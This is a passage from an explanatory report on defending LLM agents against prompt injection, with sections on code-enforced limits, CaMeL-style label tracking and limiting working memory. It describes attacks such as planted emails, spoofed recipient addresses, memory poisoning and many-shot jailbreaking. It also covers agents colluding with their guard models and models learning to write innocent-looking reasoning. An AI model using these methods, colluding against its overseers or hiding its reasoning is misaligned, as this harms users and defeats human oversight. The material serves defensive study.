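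The nearly perfect scores probably won't carry over to other settings, because Xiao and colleagues wrote the benchmark themselves and acknowledge that the rule-based checks used high-quality rules tailored to the benchmark's risks. The full system also called the guard agent an average of 10 to 16 times per task.

Like Guo and colleagues' model and its monitor, the working agent and the six checks may also share weaknesses. In the main tests, DeepSeek-V4-Pro was both the working agent and the guard agent that applied every check. The benchmark did not include attackers who tried to fool the two together.

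## Can limits enforced in code hold when the model has been fooled?

Text that fools an agent may also fool a guard model or a tired reviewer, but it has no effect on a program that never interprets it. Developers who enforce limits in code assume that the model will sometimes propose a harmful action. They define a set *C* of permitted actions, and the scaffold runs a proposed action *a* only if *a* ∈ *C*, whatever the model has written to justify it.

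This works only if the scaffold stops the action. *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight* (2026) tested five agent frameworks, the ready-made code from which developers build scaffolds. By default, all five logged a warning about an injection and then carried on. The share of attacks stopped is the share the guard detects, *p*<sub>d</sub>, times the share of warnings the scaffold acts on, *p*<sub>e</sub>, so even a perfect guard stops nothing when *p*<sub>e</sub> is zero. Making the scaffold halt at every warning cut the overall attack success rate from 48.3% to 10.8%. Some of the remaining attacks succeeded because the scaffold could not parse the guard's verdict.

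### Least privilege and sandboxes

Under the principle of least privilege, each part of a system gets only the permissions its task requires. An email assistant that suggests deletions needs to read mail but not send or delete it. Removing its tools for sending and deleting helps, and giving it a read-only login helps more, because the mail server then enforces the limit even if the scaffold has a bug.

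A sandbox is an isolated environment that restricts which files and network addresses a program can reach. It can contain much damage, but a fixed sandbox can't always block harmful actions without also blocking useful ones. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 whose user asked it to start a new project by copying a configuration file from an old one, and later to publish the project on GitHub. The file contained a private key, which the agent published with the rest of the project. Cutting off the network would have prevented the leak, but it would also have prevented the user's project from being published, and users tend to switch off sandboxes that block their work. Stolen data can also leave through any channel the sandbox permits. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that an agent whose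 sandbox allows email can still send secrets in a plausible-looking message.

Adam and colleagues propose setting limits separately for each tool call. A program analyzes a tool's code and lists its effects, such as writing files or contacting a server. The list would show, for example, that a tool described as saving files also sends usage statistics. The tool's developer wraps each effect in a small sandbox, and the scaffold sets that sandbox's limits for every call. So far they have tried a prototype on one real tool server.

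### The Rule of Two

Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", from late 2025, applies a similar idea to a whole session. It lists three properties: the agent processes untrusted input, can reach private data or sensitive systems, and can change things or communicate with the outside. An agent should have at most two of these in one session. If a task needs all three, the agent needs supervision unless it can start a new session with an empty context window.

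The rule resembles Willison's lethal trifecta but covers more kinds of damage, since its last property includes deleting mail as well as sending it. An email assistant complies if it reads everything but only makes suggestions, or if it can send private files but sees no text from strangers.

An agent with only two of the properties can still do some harm. For example, a bot that answers public questions and holds no private data could be tricked into posting a scam. Starting a new session also protects less if the agent keeps notes, because a stranger's instruction may carry over in them.

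### Rules for single calls, and ways to undo them

Permission to use a tool is not permission to use it in every way, so developers also need rules about a call's arguments and circumstances. AgentSpec, a rule language from 2025, expresses such a rule as an event that triggers it, conditions to check, and a response such as stopping the agent or asking the user. In simplified form, the email assistant's rule could read:

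```
trigger:  delete_email
check:    user has not approved deleting this email
enforce:  ask the user
```

Like any rule in code, it survives compaction.

*The Containment Gap* (Hossain, Hossain et al., 2026) tests a simple gate for an agent that processes welfare applications. The gate blocks a call if the agent has already made too many calls, if the tool is not on an approved list, or if a file path leads outside the permitted folders. All 100 test attacks succeeded without the gate and none succeeded with it. The gate added about 0.13 milliseconds per call. This shows that such gates can work with little delay, but the test was easy because every attack used a forbidden file or destination. The gate would not catch a series of permitted calls that together cause harm.

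Developers can also limit the harm from mistakes by making actions reversible. In research that Shah and Kathrotia review, saving a checkpoint after each turn that changed files or processes made it possible to restore the machine's earlier state, whereas rewinding the conversation did not. Holding outgoing actions in a buffer to be checked reduced irreversible mistakes. An email assistant could, for example, hold each message for ten minutes before sending it.

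A rollback also has to cover the agent's state. In 25 of 63 cases in one study, a model's protected decision changed because its server had kept intermediate results from an abandoned attempt, even though the scaffold had removed that attempt's text from the prompt. Rebuilding those results fixed every case. Rollbacks help more against deletion than against theft, because they can't undo an attacker having read a secret.

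### Separating control from data

A gate that checks one call at a time cannot distinguish a call caused by the user from one caused by a stranger. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem through the agent's structure. Its guiding principle is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any consequential action. The table describes five of the paper's six designs. The sixth removes text from the context, an approach the next section discusses.

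| Design | How it works | What a planted email can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing, because the model does not read it |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any outside text | Alter what goes into those calls, such as the body of a reply |
| Map-reduce | A separate model call without tools reads each email and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Cause a wrong answer about itself |
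| Dual model | One model plans and uses tools without seeing outside text, while another reads the text but has no tools | Alter the values the second model extracts, such as an address |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a complete program, which calls the tools and a tool-less model | Alter the values the program handles |

Map-reduce works well for suggesting deletions. If the model judges each email in a separate call and answers only yes or no, the planted newsletter can at worst affect the answer about itself. Gringras's map-reduce scaffold, which lowered safety scores, also split up the work, but it was not used to isolate hostile text.

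These designs make agents less flexible. An assistant cannot fix its plan in advance if the user asks it to do whatever today's emails require. A fixed plan can also cause harm. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a file assistant that commits to using only search and move commands. A malicious file could still lead it to find sensitive documents and move them to a public network drive. In an email assistant, a planted paragraph could make the model hide private information in a legitimate reply, using invisible characters.

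### CaMeL, step by step

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed the dual-model design two years before anyone had a convincing way to protect the values that pass between the models. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, adds that protection. It works in four steps:

1. A privileged model reads the user's request and the tool descriptions, but no emails or other outside data. It writes a program in a restricted version of Python.
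2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs to understand untrusted text, it passes the text to a quarantined model. This model has no tools and can only return a value.
4. The interpreter attaches labels to every value and checks them against a policy before each tool call.

For the request to suggest deletions, the privileged model might write:

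```
suggestions = []
for email in read_inbox():
    needed = quarantined_model("Does the user still need this?", email, answer=yes_or_no)
    if needed == "no":
        suggestions.append(email.subject)
show_user(suggestions)
```

When the loop reaches the planted newsletter, the quarantined model reads the paragraph asking for invoices. Even if the paragraph fools it completely, the model cannot search the user's files or send anything, and the program contains no step that does either. The attack that worked on the basic scaffold therefore fails before the system has to refuse any action.

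The labels matter when the user's own task involves sending something. Suppose the user writes, "Send this month's invoices to my accountant. The address is in the accountant's latest email." An attacker has sent an email that appears to come from the accountant and gives a different address. The program is now:

```
invoices = search_files("invoices from this month")
email    = latest_email("accountant")
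address  = quarantined_model("Find the address to use", email, answer=email_address)
send_email(to=address, attachments=invoices)
```

The user asked for every step, so an agent protected only by a fixed plan would still send the invoices to the attacker. Willison (2025) acknowledges this flaw in the original dual-model design in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*.

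CaMeL's labels record a value's sources and the people allowed to read it, as Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain. Write *S*(*v*) for the sources of a value *v* and *R*(*v*) for its permitted readers. If the program computes *v* from *v*<sub>1</sub> and *v*<sub>2</sub>, the natural rule is

*S*(*v*) = *S*(*v*<sub>1</sub>) ∪ *S*(*v*<sub>2</sub>) and *R*(*v*) = *R*(*v*<sub>1</sub>) ∩ *R*(*v*<sub>2</sub>),

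so the result inherits every source and keeps only the readers that both inputs share. A simple policy for email would then allow content *c* to go to recipient *r* only if *r* ∈ *R*(*c*).

| Value | Sources | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| `invoices` | The user's files | The user and the accountant's saved address |
| `email` | An outside sender | The user |
| `address` | An outside sender, through the quarantined model | The user |

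The attacker's address is not among the permitted readers of `invoices`, so the interpreter refuses the call to `send_email`. The refusal does not depend on identifying the email as an attack. If the extracted address had matched the saved one, the message would have gone out without interruption.

The system can ask the user to approve an unknown address instead of refusing it. This has the same weakness as other approval prompts, but the labels let the prompt show that the address came from an outside email.

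### What the protection costs

In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, with and without its label policies. Without the policies, CaMeL completed 67% of the tasks with GPT-5.2 and 71% with MiMo-v2.5, and 5 of 622 attacks succeeded. With the policies, none of 588 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 37.5% of the tasks with each model.

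Writing the program before reading any untrusted text therefore stopped most of the attacks in this test. The policies stopped the last 1% of attacks but cut the number of completed tasks by nearly half. They are still needed, because a fixed program is enough only when the attack requires a tool call that the user's task would never include, as in about two-thirds of the banking cases. An attacker who knew about CaMeL would concentrate on cases like the accountant's address, where only the labels help.

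Some of the lost tasks may be unsafe to automate at all. For example, AgentDojo asks an agent to read a file and make the payment it describes, so an attacker who could alter the file could redirect the payment. Garby and colleagues cite a similar drop for TypeGuard, which enforces comparable rules in another programming language. TypeGuard completed 15 of 21 Slack tasks without policies and 8 with them, and its developers said that many of the tasks involve flows "no secure policy would admit".

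Other tasks fail because the privileged model has to plan without seeing the data. These failures should become rarer as models get better at planning. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, ran CaMeL without label policies on professional tasks that several agents share. CaMeL lowered completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

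CaMeL also uses more computing power. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that, with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, the median task took 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens with CaMeL as with no defense.

### Successors in 2026

Several systems try to keep CaMeL's security while completing more tasks. Garby and colleagues' agent, RANDORI, first practices its program on simulated data, where mistakes do no harm. It can also "endorse" a particular untrusted value so that the program treats it as trusted. The model writes these endorsements before it sees any real data, so an attacker cannot ask for one. Endorsement still loosens the rules, however. When Garby and colleagues removed it, task completion with the model Qwen3.7-plus fell from 75% to 62.5%.

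*SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) keeps private data away from the agent's model. When the agent opens an invoice, it gets a reference number and a short summary with details such as the vendor, the amount and the due date. To send the invoice, the agent submits a complete request, and a policy engine approves exactly that request. A separate program checks the approval before retrieving and sending the invoice. If the agent changes the recipient after approval, the check fails.

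Browsers are harder to protect because the same click can open a link or delete an account, and one page can mix a shop's own text with reviews by strangers. *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) has website operators label the parts of their pages. The scaffold hides untrusted and private parts behind variables. If the agent asks to see an untrusted part, it can no longer take consequential actions without approval.

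Zverev and colleagues ran an unusually direct test of whether limits enforced in code hold when a model has been fooled. They let the attacker choose a model's output whenever it read untrusted text. No attack succeeded against SPIDES with any of five models, while 53% to 73% succeeded against SOPGuard, which asks for approval only when data moves between websites.

The table compares results from these tests. An arrow shows the change when the protection was switched on. *SPA* (2026) describes a system that applies labels across a user's successive requests, though the figures here are for single requests.

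| System | Test | Legitimate tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL with policies, GPT-5.2 | AgentDojo banking | 66.7% → 37.5% | 0.4% → 0% |
| RANDORI, GPT-5.2 | AgentDojo banking | 75.0% | 0.5% |
| SPA | AgentDojo | 53.0% → 29.0% | 0.4% → 0% |
| SecureClaw, GPT-4o mini | AgentDojo | 70.1% → 60.8% | 31.5% → 0.6% |
| SPIDES, five models | 28 simulated websites | 67.1% to 86.1% | 0% |

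RANDORI and SecureClaw appear to offer the best balance on AgentDojo, but the models and sets of tasks differ, and the banking results rest on only 16 tasks. SPIDES needed an average of 1.84 approvals per completed task, and Zverev and colleagues assumed an ideal user who can tell safe requests from unsafe ones. Real users approve too much, so SPIDES would be less secure in practice. It also depends on websites to supply correct labels.

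Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that a group of agents can be insecure even if each one runs CaMeL. In their example, one agent retrieved a planted instruction from a database and correctly treated it as data. A coordinating agent then included this data in its message to a third agent, which read the message as its user's request and emailed job applicants' details to an outside address. The researchers fixed this by sending instructions and data through separate channels and keeping the labels attached. The average attack success rate was 12.9% with no protection, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and zero with the fix. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) found that developers can reduce the number of tasks that fail because of label checks by confining sensitive tool calls to particular agents.

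In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) studied agents that control a computer through its screen. They had the privileged model write a plan covering every situation the agent might meet. These plans averaged 213 lines of code and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and about four branches on AgentDojo. At best, this approach retained 57% of a leading model's usual performance.

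CaMeLoT addresses a different weakness, which is that CaMeL discovers a forbidden step only when the program reaches it. Nikolaou and colleagues translate the program into a map of its possible runs and check rules such as

**AG**(delete ⇒ approved),

which means that on every path, at every point, a deletion requires approval. If some path breaks the rule, the checker returns that path and the privileged model can repair the program before any tool runs. Because the map simplifies loops, the checker may also reject some safe programs.

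### What the labels miss

Labels control where a value goes, but they do not show whether it is true. If the user asks for a summary of an email, a false claim in the email can appear in the summary without breaking any rule. The same applies when an assistant displays subject lines written by strangers. Any harm then depends on what the user does after reading the text.

False information can also influence which permitted step an agent takes. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. In one of their attacks, an advertisement imitates a cookie notice. The attacker adds nothing to the agent's plan, which already includes a step for closing cookie notices. The agent follows that step, clicks on the advertisement, and lands on the attacker's website.

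A policy can also permit a harmful action. In both successful attacks on RANDORI, the user's task was to pay a bill described in a file. The attacker replaced the file's contents, and the program had already approved whatever the file contained. Refusing all payments based on files would have stopped both attacks, but it would also have blocked the user's legitimate request. SecureClaw has a similar gap because it checks whether an action matches the policy but not whether the user intended it.

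Ordinary mistakes can get past information-flow labels even more easily. If the privileged model interprets "clean up my inbox" as "delete everything older than a month", the labels would not stop the deletion, because the program comes entirely from the user's request and all its labels are trusted. A separate rule on deletion would help.

Someone also has to write the policies, which for the email assistant means specifying who may read invoices, which addresses belong to the accountant and what happens when an address changes. CaMeL's developers acknowledge this burden. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, is nervous about any design that requires ordinary users to think about security policies. Making a policy stricter blocks more attacks but also brings more approval prompts.

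The software that enforces the policy can also have flaws. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's interpreter could fail to label secret information when a program skipped a step. Suppose a program changes a variable only if a bank balance is low. An unchanged variable then reveals that the balance is high, but the interpreter adds the "secret" label only when the change happens. A later step could therefore send an email based on the unlabeled variable. Garby and colleagues avoided this kind of error in RANDORI by giving a computer-checked proof that its interpreter tracks labels correctly. This guarantee still depends on developers labeling the sources correctly and checking the labels wherever a sensitive action occurs.

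### What common frameworks provide

Few developers write a scaffold from scratch, so the defaults in popular frameworks matter a lot. In *The Containment Gap*, Hossain and colleagues audited LangChain, AutoGPT and OpenAI's Agents SDK against six principles. "Optional" in the table means that a developer has to configure the protection. In several cases, the protection is also incomplete.

| Protection | LangChain | AutoGPT | OpenAI Agents SDK |
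|---|---|---|---|
| Policy check between planning and action | Optional | Absent | Optional |
| Limits on the tools in each session | Optional | Absent | Optional |
| Checks on what enters long-term memory | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Security checks at every stage | Optional | Absent | Optional |
| Verified messages between agents | Absent | Absent | Optional |
| Monitoring for unusual behavior | Optional | Optional | Optional |

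No framework provided any of the six by default. The audit by Hossain and colleagues covered what each framework's code and documentation offered at the time, not how well careful developers configure it, and the frameworks may have changed since. One verdict, that OpenAI's kit lacks a check on long-term memory, is rather harsh because the kit has no such memory built in.

Hossain and colleagues then tested the effect of a missing memory check by planting one false policy note in the memory of their LangChain benefits agent. The note said that low-income applicants from a certain region should be denied. With a small Qwen model, the agent wrongly denied 88.9% of eligible applicants from that region, and its overall accuracy fell from 91% to 56%. A short program that checked each note's source, format and wording rejected the false note and raised accuracy to 97%. The program relies on matching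 known phrases, so an attacker could probably get around it by rewording the note.

The damage was harder to see under more complicated eligibility rules. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate of wrongful denials in the targeted region rose from 0% to 75%, but overall accuracy fell only from 100% to 92.5%, so an agency that monitored only overall accuracy might not have noticed.

Many developers appear to rely on written instructions instead of such checks. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study of the rule files that agents load at the start of a session, in which 84% to 96% of the security rules had no matching control in the scaffold.

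## Why might limiting working memory make an agent safer?

The scaffold controls what the model reads at every step, so developers can limit an agent's memory in code, much as they limit its tools. Even a model that would follow a planted instruction can't do so once the instruction is no longer in its context window. But people who recommend a smaller memory for safety can mean quite different things, each supported by different arguments.

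| Limit | What it restricts | Example in the email assistant | Why it might help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | How much text fits | The window holds one page of emails instead of eleven | The agent can do less, and attackers have less room |
| Duration | How long text stays | The history starts empty for every page | Mistakes, plans and planted instructions can't build up |
| Content | Which text may enter or remain | The scaffold removes the emails before the model can send anything | Strangers' words can't affect later steps |
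| Unwritten reasoning | How much the model works out without writing it down | The model has to write out why an email is safe to delete | People and guard models can read the reasons |

Each limit can exist without the others. An agent can have a million-token window and still start every task with an empty history. A tiny window also doesn't prevent an agent from reloading the same sentence an attacker planted every day for months.

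### A small memory as a cap on ability

*Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (Trazzi and Yampolskiy, 2018) proposed limiting a machine's memory so that it could never greatly outperform people. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can handle roughly the same range of problems as people. A system is "artificially stupid" at a task if its designers have deliberately limited it to human ability. Video game designers already do this when they make enemies miss their first shot to give the player a chance.

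They argue that people could lose control of a machine that far exceeds them in nearly everything, whereas a machine with human limits would, for example, not be persuasive enough to talk its keepers into changing its code. For working memory, they start from the psychologist George Miller's finding that people can hold about 7 ± 2 items in mind. They would give the machine a short-term store with room for only two or three pointers, each leading to an item in a slower long-term store. They suggest a long-term store of about 10 million bits, a figure from Alan Turing, and consider anything above 10 gigabytes unsafe because it could hold most of a compressed copy of the English Wikipedia.

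Trazzi and Yampolskiy acknowledge that limiting the hardware is not enough. A machine that thinks no faster than a person might still think much better, and it could buy computing power online or alter its own structure. They therefore also assume software restrictions, such as a ban on the machine rewriting its own code. They concede that a machine this constrained might not be generally intelligent.

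The idea is harder to apply to language models because their knowledge is in their weights, and shrinking the context window doesn't remove any of it. A model with 100 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes.

A small window doesn't prevent an agent from completing long tasks either, if it can save its work to disk. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, reads one symbol at a time on an unlimited tape, and can in principle carry out any computation. An agent with a small window and unlimited files has a similar structure. Limiting its working memory makes it slower and more prone to error, but firmly capping its ability would also require limits on its storage and the number of steps it may take. Trazzi and Yampolskiy also proposed limiting storage and speed, but a 10-million-bit store would barely hold the email assistant's inbox.

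### A small window as a smaller target

A more modest argument is that a long context window gives attackers more room. A typical window held about 4,000 tokens at the start of 2023, and within about a year some held a million or more. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that the extra space made practical. The attacker fills the prompt with invented conversations in which an assistant complies with harmful requests, then adds a real request at the end. Against Claude 2.0, the attack never worked with 5 of these conversations but worked consistently with 256.

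The attack exploits in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt while its weights stay the same. If *n* is the number of examples, Anil and colleagues found that

−E[log *P*(harmful reply | *n* examples)] = *Cn*<sup>−α</sup> + *K*,

where *C*, α and *K* are constants that depend on the model and the task. Harmless tasks followed the same kind of curve, which suggests that a defense against the attack could also damage a useful ability.

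With the invented values *C* = 10, α = 0.5 and *K* = 0, the formula gives a typical probability of a harmful reply of about 1% with 5 examples and 54% with 256. Ordinary safety training in effect raised *C* but did not lower α. If *C* doubles to 20, the attacker needs 1,024 examples instead of 256 to reach 54%, so training increases the number of examples needed but does not stop the attack.

A shorter window limits *n* directly. The longest attacks in the study used about 70,000 tokens. If 256 examples take up that much space, a 4,000-token window holds about 15 of them, and the probability in the invented case falls to 8%. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) calls limiting the window the "simplest way to entirely prevent" the attack, but Anthropic looked for a solution that would let users keep the benefits of long inputs. In one case, screening and modifying prompts before they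 reached the model reduced the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%.

A fixed cap would also lose some of its value as models get larger, because larger models learned faster from the examples and so needed fewer of them. Attackers could shorten the prompt further by combining the method with other jailbreaks.

### How refusals change in long contexts

Long contexts might weaken refusals even when they contain no bad examples. *When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) tested this by padding AgentHarm tasks with up to 200,000 mostly random tokens. The study used the easiest version of the tasks, with step-by-step instructions, so that a failure would probably be due to the padding.

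At 200,000 tokens, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate had risen from about 5% to 40%. Grok 4 Fast's rate fell, but the size of the drop is uncertain because the paper's abstract reports a fall from about 80% to 10%, while its results section describes a fall of only about half. GPT-5 refused most harmful tasks at every length tested.

Refusals are only part of the risk. If *r*(*ℓ*) is the refusal rate with *ℓ* tokens of padding, and *c*(*ℓ*) is the share of harmful tasks the agent completes when it doesn't refuse, the share it completes overall is

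*H*(*ℓ*) = (1 − *r*(*ℓ*)) *c*(*ℓ*).

If Grok 4 Fast's refusal rate fell from 80% to 40%, it would make three times as many attempts, and if the rate fell to 10%, it would make 4.5 times as many. But the model's ability collapsed between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens, and at 200,000 it could not complete even harmless tasks. GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40%. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training caused many of the extra refusals.

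The dangerous context lengths are therefore those that weaken an agent's refusals but still let it work well. DeepSeek-V3.1 showed a mild version of this. With up to 50,000 tokens of padding, it refused slightly less often and scored higher on harmful tasks.

These results support shorter windows mainly because shorter windows make agents more predictable. Developers have tested refusals mostly on short prompts, so an agent with a short history stays closer to the conditions they tested. A shorter window does not always lead to more refusals, as the GPT-4.1-nano results show. All four models date from 2025, and newer ones may handle long inputs better.

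In the two models compared, padding after the task did more damage than padding before it, perhaps because it separated the instructions from the point where the model had to act on them. In the basic agent loop, tool results also accumulate after the user's request, which is the worse position.

### Harmful aims in scattered pieces

A long text can also hide a harmful request that has been split into pieces. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* They split 100 harmful requests into two to four fragments, none of which stated the full request, scattered the fragments through passages from books, and asked the model to describe the complete procedure. They counted a reply as unsafe only if it fully served the harmful aim.

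When the whole request appeared in one place, 15 models replied safely an average of 100% of the time with no filler and 95% with 64,000 tokens of filler. The table shows the results when the request was split into fragments, averaged over three ways of splitting it.

| Model | Safe replies, no filler | 16,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-120b | 91% | 58% | 40% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 71% | 78% |
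| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 60% | 52% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75% | 74% | 71% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 44% | 64% | 60% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 35% | 15% | 15% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8% | 19% | 22% |
| Average of 15 models | 55% | 43% | 42% |

Most of the loss came from splitting the request, which lowered the average by 45 percentage points before any filler was added. The first 16,000 tokens of filler lowered it by another 12 points, and the next 48,000 by only one. Shortening a window from 64,000 tokens to 16,000 would therefore barely have raised the average, although it would have helped GPT-oss-120b a good deal. Two of the models in the table were safer with filler than without it.

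The models could usually reconstruct a request from its fragments. GPT-oss-20b did so for 95% to 100% of comparable harmless requests, but at 64,000 tokens only about half of its replies to the harmful ones were safe. Longer reasoning made replies safer. At the same length, GPT-oss-120b gave safe replies 12% of the time at its lowest reasoning setting and 63% at its highest.

### Longer histories and cooperation

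An agent's own past can also change its behavior. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of the same model play games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player gains by acting selfishly but all do better if everyone cooperates. Seven models played four such games for up to 500 rounds, and the number of past rounds they could see varied from none to 80.

Longer histories reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92.1% of the time with a history of two rounds and 20.6% of the time with a history of 80. In the other ten combinations, cooperation stayed at 95% or higher at every history length.

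One explanation is that a long history keeps a selfish move and the retaliation it provokes in the prompt for many rounds, while a short history soon drops them. To separate the effect of length from that of content, Liu and colleagues replaced the real history with an invented record of cooperation without changing the prompt's length. Cooperation recovered substantially, so the players were reacting at least partly to what the history contained.

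With no history of past rounds, most models played selfishly, and in two of the games they hardly cooperated at all. Where longer histories reduced cooperation, it usually peaked with a history of five rounds or fewer. A developer who wanted cooperative agents would therefore need to find a suitable length.

Training may also increase cooperation without shortening the history an agent sees. Liu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on examples of reasoning about long-term benefits in one game. With 80 rounds visible, its cooperation rose by 15 to 79 percentage points across the four games. However, 98% of the selected examples ended in a cooperative move, so the training may partly have taught the model to cooperate regardless of the reasoning.

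Cooperation is also an imperfect proxy for safety. It is desirable when two assistants are scheduling a meeting, but not when an agent and the guard model that checks it cooperate against their user.

### Bounded tasks with a fresh start

Eric Drexler argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that powerful AI does not have to be a single agent with lasting goals. It could instead be a collection of services that each perform particular tasks. In *The Open Agency Model*, he adds that an agent with an open-ended goal may have reason to gain power in secret, while a bounded task has limited time and money. In this model, some systems would propose plans, others would criticize them and carry them out in small steps, and people would make the important choices.

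Drexler's *Role Architectures* (2023) recommends using language models as "episodic agents", which treat each task in a series as an independent trial. The model and the software around it stay the same from one task to the next, and nothing from the last task carries over. A passive model already works this way unless a scaffold gives it a history of earlier tasks.

For the email assistant, limiting working memory means starting with a fresh history on every page, as described earlier. In the original run, the model reads a planted email from page three on nine successive calls before compaction, whereas with a fresh history it reads the email once. If each reading had an independent 1% chance of triggering the attack, the total risk would fall from about 9% to 1%. The readings are not independent, so the benefit is probably smaller.

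Starting afresh on each page also reduces computation. Reading the first eleven pages in separate calls of about 10,500 tokens each would take about 116,000 input tokens instead of 605,000. But the assistant could no longer notice that an email on page nine corrects one on page two.

Drexler accepts in *Role Architectures* that some tasks need lasting storage, such as an engineering system that keeps adding designs to a library, although summaries of his proposal sometimes present it as a rule to erase all memory after every small task. People should then be able to inspect the stored information, where it came from and how the system uses it. Drexler concedes that this may be hard without losing some capability. RAND's *Memory Management, Delete When Able, Encrypt or Purge Stored Prompts and Results* similarly recommends disabling, encrypting or deleting stored memory once an AI system no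 longer needs it. This keeps private data and old tool results from turning up in later sessions, where they can do harm.

Drexler also sees short memories as a barrier to collusion, in which AI systems that are supposed to check each other work together against people. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, he argues that collusion is easier when a few similar systems communicate freely and meet repeatedly, and harder when many different systems make "history-blind, single-move decisions". Liu and colleagues' results partly fit this, since most models cooperated little when they had no history. But some models cooperated almost all the time regardless of what they could remember, and long histories often reduced cooperation. Erasing memory is therefore not a sufficient defense, and Drexler's other conditions matter too, especially using systems that differ from one another.

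There are several objections to this approach:

- Very capable systems might collude without any shared history, because each could predict what the others would do. Experiments with today's models in simple games can't settle this.
- Planning a large project may itself require a dangerously capable system. *Role Architectures* points out that proposing a long-term plan can be a short task, so a time limit does not keep a plan's ambitions small. Drexler relies on separate critics and human choice to catch a bad plan.
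- Readers of Drexler's essay doubted that such an arrangement would be fast or cheap enough to compete with a single agent. They also worried that the system as a whole could develop harmful tendencies, such as pressure for ever larger budgets, even if each part behaved well.
- Information can survive outside the official memory. Drexler himself imagines users posting a system's output on web pages that the same system later reads. The email assistant's drafts and folder labels could carry messages forward in a similar way.

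Splitting a job into small tasks can also hide a harmful purpose from the model. Fu and colleagues placed all the fragments in one window, so the models had a chance to recognize the request. If each fragment went to a separate call with no shared history, every call might look harmless, leaving the models no reason to refuse. A guard model or a person, for example, would then have to review the whole job to recognize the harm.

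### Removing text before the next step

Limiting content means removing particular text even when the context window has room for it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call this context minimization and propose it as one of their designs for resisting prompt injection. In their example, a customer asks a sales assistant for a quote on a car and slips in an instruction to offer a large discount. The model first turns the message into a database search. The scaffold then deletes the message, and the model writes the quote from the search results alone.

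In the email assistant, the text to remove is the emails. A scaffold could handle the inbox like this:

```
suggested = []
for page in inbox:
    context = instructions + user_request + page
    answer = model(context, tools=none)
    suggested = suggested + valid_email_numbers(answer, page)
    # the page and the model's remarks are not kept
show_subject_lines(suggested)    # ordinary code, no model call
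```

Suppose page three contains the newsletter with the attacker's request for the user's invoices. The model has no tools while it reads that page, so it cannot search for the invoices or send them. If it writes the attacker's instruction into its answer, the code discards everything except valid email numbers. When the user later asks the assistant to send an invoice to the accountant, the sending tool is available, but the newsletter is no longer in the window. In the basic scaffold, the model would have the tool and the newsletter at the same time.

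Withholding the tools is essential because removing text protects only later steps, and an attack can succeed in a single call that includes both the planted text and a tool the attacker can use.

An agent is also safer if its scaffold carries little information forward. A yes or no for each of 25 emails is 25 bits, less information than two tokens can hold, so an attacker cannot fit an instruction into it. The 300 tokens of remarks that the assistant originally wrote about each page would leave plenty of room for an instruction. An attacker can still use the 25 bits to influence the suggestions, for example by getting the model to list a neighboring email that the user needs. Judging each email in a separate call, as in the map-reduce design, would prevent one email from affecting the judgment of another.

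Tool-result clearing looks similar, but it is meant to save space, so a planted email could stay in the context window for many steps. If the model repeated the email's instruction in its own remarks, that copy could stay even longer.

Context minimization cannot help when the next step depends on the untrusted text. If the user asks the assistant to answer one of the suggested emails, the scaffold has to load that email again while the assistant is able to write a reply. The developer then needs another guardrail, such as CaMeL's labels or the user's approval of the final message. Removing too much can also cause mistakes. A scaffold that deletes the user's original message may delete the rule about asking first.

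### Reasoning that stays unwritten

A model does only a fixed amount of computation for each token, so it usually has to write down the intermediate steps of long reasoning and read them back. A person or guard model can then inspect these steps in the context window before the agent acts. If the email assistant writes that it will delete an invoice because a file has a similar name, a reviewer can spot the mistake in time. This advantage may not last, because more capable models can work out more before writing anything, and researchers are developing models that pass numerical states from one step to the next instead of words. Training can also make the written reasoning less reliable, because a model that loses reward for suspicious reasoning may learn to write innocent-looking text while acting as before. The models that seldom mentioned the hints they had used show that the record is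 already incomplete. Developers can preserve some of the benefit by avoiding designs that move reasoning out of text, and by not rewarding models for how harmless their reasoning looks.

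## What happens to safety when working memory is limited in practice?

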